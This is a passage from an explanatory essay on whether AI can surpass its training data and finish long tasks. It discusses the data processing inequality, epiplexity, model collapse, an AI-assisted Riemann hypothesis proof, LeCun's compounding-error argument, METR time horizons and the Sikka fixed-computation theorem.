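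AlphaZero is consistent with the data processing inequality. The rules of chess determine the best moves in every position. Someone with unlimited computation would have no uncertainty about them, so *X* has zero entropy and the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0. This is true but has no bearing on how well anything plays chess. Turing's remark about consequences applies here, since AlphaZero used thousands of hours of computing to work out consequences that the rules had already fixed.

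Chess suits learning by self-play unusually well, because a computer can play millions of games quickly and the rules determine the result of each one exactly. A computer can't try out millions of courses of cancer treatment in the same way. AlphaZero is therefore a counterexample to the claim that no system can surpass the human knowledge in its data, but it is much weaker evidence about subjects that have no such rules.

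### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues set out to define a kind of information that computing can create. They start from three statements that are provable for an observer with unlimited computing power but hard to square with experience:

1. Deterministic processing cannot increase information.
2. The total information in data is the same in whatever order one reads it.
3. A model that learns to predict data can at best match the process that produced the data.

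From the third statement, they note, one could reasonably conclude that AI trained on human data cannot surpass human intelligence.

Their proposal splits the information in data into a structured part and a random part, as these appear to an observer with limited time. Among all programs *P* that run within a time limit *T*, take the one that minimises:

|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of further bits needed to specify the data *X* given the program. The epiplexity of the data is the length of the best program, and the second term for that program is the data's time-bounded entropy. Coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program that assigns every sequence the same probability does as well as any other. The sequence 010101... has little epiplexity and little time-bounded entropy. Ordinary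 text has high epiplexity, because the best program for it is long and encodes many regularities.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much information each has absorbed. The simpler method subtracts the network's final error from its error at each step and adds up the differences. If the errors on five successive examples were 9, 6, 4, 3 and 3 bits, the estimate would be 6 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0, or 10 bits. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this method is not rigorous. A stricter method counts the bits needed to train a second network on samples from the first, and takes 2 to 10 times as long. The simpler method usually gives figures several times higher, but the two give mostly the same ranking of datasets.

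Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict cellular automata. These are rows of black and white cells in which each cell repeatedly updates its colour based on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The models were given random rows of 64 cells and had to predict each row after 48 applications of a rule. They soon predicted rule 15 perfectly and had little to learn from it. They made no progress on rule 30, as if its output were random. On rule 54 they kept improving with more computing and learned a good deal of structure. The three rules are about equally short and took the same computing to run, so whether a computation creates structure, noise or neither depends on the specific computation.

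A second experiment tested whether the order of data matters. Finzi and colleagues trained some models on chess games with the moves listed before the final position, and others on the same games with the position first. Inferring the moves from the position is harder, and the models trained to do it absorbed more structure. They were later about as good as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

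Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that a model has learned anything useful. Epiplexity can even fall as ability rises. In another test with rule 54, models with modest computing power learned more and more shortcuts, such as how moving patterns collide. Above a certain amount of computing power, a model that worked through the steps one at a time did better with a much shorter program, and the measured epiplexity suddenly dropped.

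It is debatable whether this creates information or only changes what the word means. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes the process as making hidden structure explicit for observers with limited computing power, while the total amount of information stays the same. In a blog post about earlier work of this kind, Lydia Nottingham objects that the processing function itself contains information. For example, decrypting a message by brute force requires knowing enough of the language to recognise the right answer, and somebody had to learn that from other data, which the equations leave out. The objection is fair where the function is a large trained model. It has much less force against AlphaZero, because its learning procedure is too short to contain megabytes of chess knowledge and the rest came from computing.

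### How imitators surpass their sources

The data processing inequality compares a language model with all of its training data together. No single person contributed all of that data, so the inequality does not rule out a model that surpasses every individual contributor. Language models do start out by imitating people, which looks like a less promising way to surpass them than playing against oneself.

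Suppose three judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4 per cent of the time, more often than any single judge. With 101 such judges, it would be right more than 99.99 per cent of the time. But if the judges all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 70 per cent of the time.

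Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. From about a billion games played on the website Lichess in 2023, they selected those by players rated below a certain level. They trained small language models to predict the next character in the records of these games, without telling the models the rules or showing them a board. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. The models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500.

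They did so only at a low "temperature", a setting that makes a model choose its most likely move nearly every time. At the ordinary setting, a model picks each move about as often as the players in its data would, and Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, such a model cannot beat the best of those players. Lowering the temperature amounts to taking a majority vote, which helps because weak players blunder in different ways but often agree on the good move. The first model chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6 per cent of the time at low temperature and 22.6 per cent at the ordinary setting. Low temperature also makes the moves more predictable, so the model played best when its output had the least entropy, which is a problem for Holloway's argument.

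A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players were too alike, and found that their moves varied less. They also say that a model's removal of errors is not evidence that it can find solutions no human expert could. A vote cannot pick a move that none of the voters considered. But the paper's theory also covers experts with different specialities, and a model that learned from all of them would know more than any one of them.

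Predicting text can require more than taking a majority vote over the training data. The If Anyone Builds It piece *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* gives the example of Tycho Brahe, the astronomer who recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s without discovering the laws they follow. Imagine an AI, trained on texts up to 1601, that has to predict each entry in Brahe's journal. To predict the position he will record for Mars the next day, it helps to understand how planets move, even though Brahe never did. The information was in his records, since Johannes Kepler later used them to work out that the orbits are ellipses.

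Finzi and colleagues quote a similar point that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made about detective stories. To predict the name the detective reveals at the end, a model has to solve the crime from the clues, even though the author may have chosen the murderer first and written the clues afterwards.

Finzi and colleagues built a small example of this. A program made a random table of how often each of eight symbols follows each of the others, generated a sequence of 512 symbols from it, and blanked out part of the table. A model trained to predict the sequences learned to work out the missing entries from the symbols it had already seen, which the program never had to do because it had the whole table.

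These examples show that training on human records can reward abilities that the people who made the records lacked, but not that training will produce those abilities. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions studies in which language models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies failed to apply Newton's mechanics. A model can predict orbits fairly well from rules of thumb, and such rules may be easier to learn than the law of gravitation.

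### Model collapse

The pessimists are right about one important case. If a model produces text, a second model trains only on that text, a third trains on the second's output and so on, quality tends to fall. Researchers call this model collapse. Writing *Z*ₜ for the model in generation *t*, the data processing inequality gives:

*I*(*X*; *Z*ₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Z*ₜ)

When each model is trained on the output of the one before it, rare content disappears first. Suppose a phrase appears in one of every thousand sentences, and each model simply reproduces the frequencies in a sample of 1,000 sentences from the previous model. The phrase has a 37 per cent chance of missing the first sample, and once it is gone, no later model can bring it back. The data processing inequality only rules out gains in information, so the losses come from limited samples and imperfect training.

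In one example, Li and colleagues trained a model to judge whether answers met a user's requirements, let it infer those requirements itself, and then trained it repeatedly on its own verdicts. The answers stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer in each round until it rejected nearly all of them. Each round's criticisms looked reasonable in isolation.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, make a more careful case than Holloway's. They argue that training a model to reproduce its predecessor's output gives no reason to expect improvement, since perfect training would produce an exact copy. A change counts as progress only by some outside standard. They do not claim that self-improvement is impossible. A system could get its standard from experiments, measurements or proof checkers, with very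 little human involvement.

Even a little real data can prevent collapse. In a simple model that Zenil and colleagues analyse, each generation learns from a mixture of real data and its predecessor's output, and the share of real data in the mixture removes the same share of the remaining error. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error left after *t* generations is 1/(*t* + 1) of the original, so it approaches zero even though the share of real data does too. If the shares shrink faster, such as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, more than half of the original error always remains.

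Li and colleagues extend the inequality to cover outside checks. If *S* is a signal such as a test result, then:

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *D*) + *I*(*X*; *S* | *D*)

Training on a model's own output can then help if *S* contains information about *X* that the data did not. This account fits experiments and measurements well but mathematics less well, even though proof checkers are among Li and colleagues' main examples. If the training data already include the proof checker's rules, its verdicts follow from the data, and the extra term is zero. Models still improve, because knowing the rules is different from having worked out which proofs pass. Explaining that gain requires something like epiplexity, which takes into account how much computation is needed.

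### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about whether reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers teaches a model anything or only brings out what it could already do.

Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after such training. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given a great many attempts. This suggests that training had made the models more likely to produce solutions the original models could already find. Researchers at Nvidia replied in the same year that longer training on more varied tasks had produced models that solved some problems that the original model failed on every attempt.

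Turing noticed one reason to expect modest results from training by reward. He wrote that if a teacher communicates with a pupil only through rewards and punishments, the information that gets through cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. A million pass-or-fail marks carry at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. Also, if a model never produces a correct answer, the reward has nothing to reinforce.

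However, the difference between adding an ability and bringing out an existing one can be slight. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256, so by the many-attempts standard it already has the ability, but a user who asks once will rarely see it. Similarly, a model that gets each step of a 20-step solution right half the time will complete the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate to 95 per cent per step, the model will complete it more than a third of the time, so the solution is new for practical purposes even though the model could already do every step.

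Even if Yue and colleagues are right about the methods they tested, it doesn't follow that a model's output stays within what people have written. A model may be able to combine known steps in an order nobody has tried.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof was certainly not in Claude's training data. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes Alpöge as a serious number theorist, a junior fellow at Harvard who now works at Anthropic. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument.

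In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein records the checks he ran at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker found no errors in the nearly 1.5 million declarations behind them.

Alpöge did a substantial part of the work. By his own account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started with an easier version of the setting and steered the work towards another in which he hoped two ideas would combine. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof is therefore poor evidence that an AI could have done this alone, but it is strong evidence against the claim that AI can only return what people have already put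 into it. Alpöge had no proof either before the two of them found one, which weakens the case for crediting the new information to him.

A defender of Holloway might say that the proof was already implicit in the axioms. That is true, but it is also true of every theorem humans have proved. An AI limited to making explicit what is implicit in known facts could still, in principle, do all of mathematics and much of science and engineering.

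### Facts that leave no trace

The limit still holds for facts that the data do not reflect at all. If *I*(*X*; *D*) is zero, then *I*(*X*; *Z*) is zero too, for any model and any amount of computing.

The data processing inequality guarantees the secrecy of some encrypted messages but not others. Suppose somebody scrambles a message with a random key as long as the message, uses the key only once and then destroys it. Every message of that length is equally compatible with the scrambled text, so even a superintelligence could not read it. Ordinary encryption uses a short key for a long message. Usually only one key turns the text into sensible English, so the scrambled text contains enough information to recover the message, which stays secret only because finding the key takes so much computation.

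For many practical questions, the data contain part of the answer. Existing chemical and biological data provide some evidence about whether a new drug will be safe, and a better model could extract more of it, but eventually somebody has to give the drug to patients. Generating more data from a model does not replace that test. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) examines training a generator on a set of measurements and then adding its output to them. The artificial series contain no information about the system beyond what was in the real sample. They can still reduce noise in an estimate, but once the generator's own errors dominate, adding more series doesn't help.

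Stone (2025), in *Why Bigger Training Sets Must Yield Diminishing Returns*, argues that even real data help less and less. He calculates that when a learner already has *n* examples, one more adds at most ½ log₂((*n* + 1)/*n*) bits. That is half a bit when *n* is 1 and about 0.0007 bits when *n* is 1,000. The formula comes from estimating a single average, whereas a large model estimates a vast number of quantities. It also sets no ceiling, since each doubling of the data adds another half a bit. And it treats all examples alike, though a well-chosen experiment can settle a question that a million more routine observations would not help answer.

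An AI can need new observations without needing people to supply them. Zenil and colleagues point out that an autonomous system could read instruments, query databases and run its own experiments. If Brahe had kept no journal, an AI trained on the books of 1601 would have had a poor idea of where Mars stood on a particular night, but it could have looked if it had a telescope.

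## Compounding errors, fixed computation and the claim that language models cannot finish long tasks

A language model may know how to do every step of a long task and still fail to finish it. Two arguments, one from probability and one from the theory of computation, conclude that language models must fail once a task is long or complex enough, whatever they have learned.

Yann LeCun made the first argument in a series of posts that Scrapbox's *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces. Language models are autoregressive, meaning that they produce one token at a time and each token depends on the ones before it. Let *e* be the probability that any given token "exits the tree of 'correct' answers". An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability:

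*P* = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If *e* is 1 per cent, a 100-token answer is correct 37 per cent of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004 per cent. LeCun accepted that training can reduce *e* but thought it could never eliminate the problem. According to the trade publication PPC Land, his slides from September 2025 described autoregressive models as "doomed" and the problem as "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

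The formula assumes that errors are independent, which LeCun calls "a very strong assumption" in a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the formula also assumes that *e* is the same at every position and that a model can never recover from an error.

### What counts as an error

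Suppose a model writes that 17 × 6 is 112, notices the mistake and changes the answer to 102. If a corrected answer counts as correct, the model did not exit the tree of correct answers when it wrote 112, because a correct answer could still follow. In that case *e* is the chance of a mistake that can't be corrected later, which may be far smaller than the chance of an ordinary slip. If a corrected answer doesn't count, *e* is the rate of ordinary slips, but a low *P* no longer means that the model's final answer is wrong.

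With the first meaning, the formula doesn't even need independence. Let *e*ₜ be the chance that token *t* ruins an answer that was still correct up to that point. Then, however the tokens influence one another:

*P* = (1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂) … (1 − *e*ₙ)

This follows from the definition of probability, so it rules out very little. If every *e*ₜ is 1 per cent, we get LeCun's formula. But if the values are 1/100, 1/400, 1/900 and so on, *P* never falls below 98 per cent, however long the answer. The argument therefore needs the linking premise that the risk of a fatal error doesn't shrink quickly as the answer grows, and only evidence about real models can establish that.

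### Recovering from mistakes

Miranda proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a model in which a system moves between two states, on track and off track. Suppose that at each step it has a 1 per cent chance of slipping if it is on track, and a 20 per cent chance of recovering if it is not. If *p*ₜ is the probability of being on track after *t* steps, then:

*p*ₜ₊₁ = 0.99*p*ₜ + 0.2(1 − *p*ₜ)

The probability of being on track settles at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.01), or about 95 per cent, however long the task. If recovery is impossible, the formula reduces to LeCun's and the probability falls towards zero as the task gets longer. Even if recovery were as unlikely as slipping, at 1 per cent per step, the system would be on track half the time in the long run. Miranda reports no measurements of which version fits real systems better.

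In the forum discussion *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, one commenter replied that models which reason before answering often write down a wrong answer and then revise it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. Another noted that LeCun's argument would apply equally to evolution and science, where natural selection and experiments remove errors, and to people, who write books one word at a time.

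A defender of LeCun offered a stronger version of the argument. Suppose a model's token choices differ from human writing by *D* bits per token on average. The model is then about 2ⁿᴰ times more likely than a person to produce a typical *n*-token text of its own. If *D* is 0.1, that factor is about 10³⁰ after 1,000 tokens. The model therefore ends up continuing text unlike anything in its training data, which it has had little chance to learn to do.

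But text that is improbable in this sense can still be coherent. The styles of two novelists differ by some number of bits per word, so even if the difference is slight, a whole novel by one is astronomically unlikely to have come from the other. The defender had a better point about where models could learn to recover from mistakes. The internet is full of grammatical slips followed by correct sentences, but scientific papers rarely include the failed attempts that came before the result. Reinforcement learning may fill part of this gap, because it can reward a model for reaching the right answer after an early mistake.

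An outside checker also makes recovery easier. If each step of a proof succeeds half the time and a program catches every failure, a 1,000-step proof takes about 2,000 attempts at individual steps. Without the checker, getting all 1,000 steps right would take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts at the whole proof. Even at one error per million lines, an unchecked proof as long as the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have only about a 4 in 100 million chance of having no errors.

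LeCun's own redesign includes something like a checker. He wants a network that scores how well an answer fits a question, and a system that revises a draft in an abstract internal form until the score is good, then turns it into words. When Fridman asked whether language models could already do something like this, LeCun said they could generate many answers and select the best, but that this was "incredibly wasteful". Saying that a fix is inefficient is a much weaker objection than saying that the problem cannot be fixed.

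### Key tokens and ordinary tokens

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, drop the assumption that every token carries the same risk. They separate *k* key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, from ordinary ones that grammar and the surrounding text largely determine:

*P* ≈ (1 − *e*ₖₑᵧ)ᵏ × (1 − *e*ₙₒₙ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

They expect *e*ₙₒₙ, the error rate for ordinary tokens, to approach zero as context accumulates. The result then depends on how *k* grows with the length of the text. If key tokens go wrong 1 per cent of the time and ordinary tokens never do, the chances of a correct answer are:

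| Number of key tokens | 1,000 tokens in all | 10,000 tokens in all |
|---|---|---|
| Every token | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 9% of tokens | 40% | 0.01% |
| Square root of the total | 73% | 37% |
| Never more than 50 | 61% | 61% |

Arbuzov and colleagues think *k* grows more slowly than the text and sometimes stops growing, since even a book-length argument may depend on a limited number of decisions. But one of their main pieces of evidence is a finding that about 9 per cent of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If that share stays the same in longer texts, the chance that the whole text is correct still falls exponentially, though about eleven times more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured *k* and the two error rates on the same benchmark, and that they have not fitted their curves to data.

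### Measuring errors over many steps

The same mathematics can support optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate the length of task *H* that a model completes with probability *s* if it gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects itself:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

A model that is 99 per cent accurate per step has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps, and one that is 99.9 per cent accurate has the same chance at 693 steps. An improvement of 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps can therefore let a model finish tasks ten times as long.

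Sinha and colleagues then tested models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. Each turn, they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99 per cent accuracy per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

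To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with versions containing a chosen proportion of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and making them larger did not fix this. One likely reason is that a model trained to continue text plausibly will tend to follow mistakes with more mistakes. But Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

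Sinha and colleagues also tested how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, managed at most six, while DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons first, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent and it never corrected any, its error rate would be about one in 10,000 steps. These are 2025 models, and the researchers describe their results as observations about current models rather than inherent properties of the design.

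Other tests show that accuracy can fall faster than LeCun's formula predicts. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had five models replace letters by a fixed rule, add long numbers and multiply strings of symbols used in quantum mechanics. They usually posed 100 problems at each length and did not let the models run programs. Independent errors could not explain any of the 19 curves of accuracy against problem length. Accuracy was high for short problems and then collapsed at a length between 7 and 344 steps, depending on the model and the task.

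One equation that fits their results reasonably well is:

*P* = exp(−*βNα*ᴺ⁻¹)

*N* is the number of steps, *β* is the basic error rate, and *α* measures how much the error rate rises as the problem gets longer. If *α* is 1, errors are independent. With a *β* of 0.001 and an *α* of 1.05, a model would complete 95 per cent of 20-step problems, 58 per cent of 50-step problems and almost no 100-step problems. With *α* at 1, it would still complete 90 per cent of the 100-step problems. Showing that errors are not independent is therefore not enough to refute LeCun, because a model whose errors depend on each other can complete even fewer problems than one whose errors are independent.

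Hou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro split a multiplication into parts and then combine the answers. The length at which it succeeded half the time rose from about 80 to 136 with two parts and to 155 with three. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash lost much of the benefit because it made mistakes when combining the parts. An ordinary computer program could do all of these tasks without error, so we can infer little from these results about agents that can write and run one.

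*LongProc* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2025) had earlier tested 23 models on procedures such as turning web pages into tables. Many did badly once the answer ran to thousands of tokens, making more mistakes in the later parts.

### The "process collapse" theorem

Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, tries to prove that long reasoning must break down even if the task has no branches to search. Liao defines a model's decision advantage, *ρ*, as the probability that the correct conclusion is true minus the probability that it is false, given the model's internal state. If each step multiplies the difference between being on a correct path and being on an incorrect one by at most *η*, which is less than 1, then after *L* steps:

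*ρ*(*L*) ≤ *ρ*₀ × *η*ᴸ

If *η* is 0.99 and *ρ* starts at 0.9, for example, it falls below 0.1 after about 219 steps. Liao calls this process collapse.

The exponential decay comes from the assumption about *η*, which Liao says is idealised rather than derived. The assumption is doubtful for a language model whose earlier text remains available. If two models start from different prompts and keep those prompts in context, their states remain fully distinguishable after a million tokens, so *η* is 1 and the bound never falls. A model might still lose information when its text exceeds the context window, or fail to use information it has. But these failures depend on the model and don't follow from producing tokens one at a time.

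Liao also assumes a single path with no resets, no backtracking and no outside information that could remove the accumulated uncertainty. His analysis leaves out tools, external memory and groups of agents. He explicitly denies that long reasoning is impossible, and concludes that it has to be broken into shorter segments with stable points between them. Hou and colleagues' results with divided problems are consistent with that conclusion.

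### Tasks that take people hours

How well an AI adds numbers is a poor guide to how well it will do an engineer's job. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that agents can finish by the time a human expert needs to do them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, which was about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The paper attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

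*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in early 2026. The 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

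LeCun's formula is compatible with this growth, because it sets no fixed limit on task length. Halving the error rate *e* roughly doubles the length of task that a model finishes half the time. According to Cotra, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, so if the formula holds, the error rate halved about that often. Better recovery from errors could have produced the same growth with a smaller fall in the error rate.

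Repeating the same tasks provides a more direct test. METR normally gives an agent six attempts at each one. If random slips determined success on tasks near a model's horizon, each attempt would be like a coin flip, and all six would have the same result on only about one task in 32. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its success therefore depended much more on the particular task than it would if the risk of error per minute were constant.

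Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that systematic errors in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

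A 50 per cent success rate is too low for many uses. If the risk of failure were constant over time, a model with a 12-hour horizon would reach 99 per cent reliability only on tasks of up to about 10 minutes. METR has not measured horizons at 99 per cent, because that would take many more tasks, but it expects them to grow similarly to the others.

The November update also found that models are weaker at work that requires judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is roughly what we would expect from the recovery model, since an agent can run its code to see whether it works but has no equally quick way to discover that a research idea is bad. Poor judgment from the start would produce the same result, though, so we can't tell from these tests how much of the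 gap comes from missed errors.

### A fixed amount of computing per token

The second argument, made by Sikka and Sikka (2025) in *Hallucination Stations*, is that some tasks need more computing than a language model performs. It does not depend on chance. Wired brought the argument to a wider audience in January 2026.

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of network in which each token can draw on information from the tokens before it. For a prompt of *N* tokens, each represented by a list of *d* numbers, comparing the tokens takes about *N*² × *d* operations. The number of operations doesn't depend on how hard the question is. Sikka and Sikka found that a small Llama model performed exactly 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt, whether the prompt asked the model to explain renewable energy or solve an algebra problem.

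Their theorem concerns a prompt of *N* tokens that contains a computational task of complexity O(*n*³) or higher, where *n* is the size of the problem and is less than *N*. O(*n*³) means that the number of steps grows in proportion to the cube of *n*. According to the theorem, a language model, or an agent based on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response". They also count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it without properly carrying out the task.

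The proof relies on a 1965 result by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, who showed that, given sufficiently more time, a computer can solve problems it could not solve before. Some problems therefore need more than *N*² × *d* steps, and a model limited to that many cannot solve them.

One of Sikka and Sikka's main examples is multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers). The schoolbook method takes *n*³ multiplications for two *n* × *n* matrices, but a prompt that contains both matrices has at least 2*n*² tokens. If *n* is 100, the method needs a million multiplications, while *N* is at least 20,000 and *N*² is at least 400 million. The model therefore performs more than enough operations, even before we multiply by *d*, and the theorem's counting argument does not apply. The model may still get the answer wrong, because training has not necessarily taught it to use those operations to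 multiply matrices.

The result by Hartmanis and Stearns also doesn't show that matrix multiplication needs a lot of time. It guarantees only that some problems do. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply matrices faster than *n*³.

The argument works better when a short prompt sets an enormous task. Sikka and Sikka give the example of listing every string of *k* tokens. With only two tokens to choose from and a *k* of 50, there are about 10¹⁵ strings.

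### Writing more tokens and using tools

A model does more computing when it writes a longer answer. LeCun makes a similar complaint about fixed computation, but he correctly says that the total is proportional to the number of tokens produced. The Llama model used about 6.4 billion operations per token, so 10,000 tokens of working would take at least 64 trillion operations. The model could carry out a long calculation by writing down each small step and reading it back. The limit of *N*² × *d*, where *N* is the length of the prompt, applies only if the model has to answer immediately.

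DeepSeek's results in the addition test fit this well. DeepSeek-V3 had to produce the total directly and could not get past six additions, but DeepSeek-R1 could write out its working and got past 100. R1 is an autoregressive model, and it works longer on harder problems by producing more tokens. LeCun told Fridman that people think longer about harder problems but language models could not, and he expected systems that could to have a design "extremely different" from autoregressive models.

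Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape their theorem, though they describe this as an intuition to examine in later work. The first of their two reasons is that each token still comes from the same limited operation, and a single step of reasoning may need more computation than that operation provides. But any calculation a computer can do consists of very small steps, so a model can split a step that is too large into smaller ones.

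The second is that models have far fewer tokens available than many complex tasks need. This is true of some tasks. Sikka and Sikka cite work by Apple researchers on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time. Solving it takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* disks, or 1,023 for 10 disks and more than a million for 20. Reasoning models failed on the larger versions. Sinha and colleagues point out that the models followed the correct plan for many steps before going wrong, which suggests that they had the right method but made a mistake in carrying it out.

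An agent can also pass the calculation to an ordinary program. Multiplying two large matrices takes a few lines of code, and the computer that runs the code is not limited to *N*² × *d* operations. Sikka and Sikka include agents in their theorem, but their proof counts only the operations inside the language model. The same reasoning would imply that no accountant can audit a large company, because a person can do only a limited amount of mental arithmetic in a minute.

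They accept some of this. They mention combining language models with other software as a way around the limits, and write that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". But most agents are systems of this kind, so these qualifications undo much of what the theorem claims about agents.

### Checking an answer and finding one

Sikka and Sikka also argue that one agent cannot reliably check another's work, because checking is often harder than doing the task. If they were right, that would undermine the recovery model, since an agent has to notice a mistake before it can repair it.

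Sikka and Sikka use the example of the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes, and they say an agent would have to compare a proposed route with all of them to confirm that it is the shortest. This holds only because they rule out shortcuts. A method from 1962 finds the exact shortest route through *n* cities in roughly *n*² × 2ⁿ steps, or about 400 million for 20 cities. A delivery company that only wants a route shorter than 500 kilometres can check a proposed route by adding up 20 distances.

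They then argue that, in general, if a task takes *n*³ steps, checking the result must also take at least *n*³ steps. Matrix multiplication is a counterexample. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to test whether a matrix *C* is the product of *A* and *B*. The checker picks a random list *r* of zeros and ones, works out *A*(*Br*) and *Cr*, and compares them. This takes three multiplications of a matrix by a list, or about 3*n*² steps, without multiplying *A* by *B*.

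Suppose the rows of *A* are (1, 2) and (3, 4), and those of *B* are (5, 6) and (7, 8). The rows of the correct product are (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the claimed product *C* has 51 as its last number. If *r* is (0, 1), then *Br* is (6, 8) and *A*(*Br*) is (22, 50), while *Cr* is (22, 51), so the test catches the error. If *r* is (1, 0), both results are (19, 43) and the test misses it.

A wrong matrix passes at most half the time, because the test multiplies the error in each wrong entry of *C* by one of the random digits. Whatever the other digits are, at most one of that digit's two values can make the errors in that row cancel. After 20 tests with fresh random lists, the chance of missing an error is less than one in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the 20 tests take about 60 million steps, while the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications.

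Many other answers are easier to check than to find. We can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them. But Sikka and Sikka are right that this isn't always true. Confirming that a complicated program works for every possible input can be extremely hard, because the number of states it can be in grows exponentially with the number of its parts. A model can run its code on a thousand test cases, fix whatever fails, and still miss a mistake that appears only in a case it didn't test.

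### Where the two limits apply

LeCun's formula is a reasonable first approximation for a model that writes its output once, cannot revise it and needs every token to be right. For example, if a model copies out a 10,000-digit number directly and gets digit 4,000 wrong, noticing the error afterwards does not make the answer correct. In such cases the formula may even overestimate the model's chance of success, as Hou and colleagues found.

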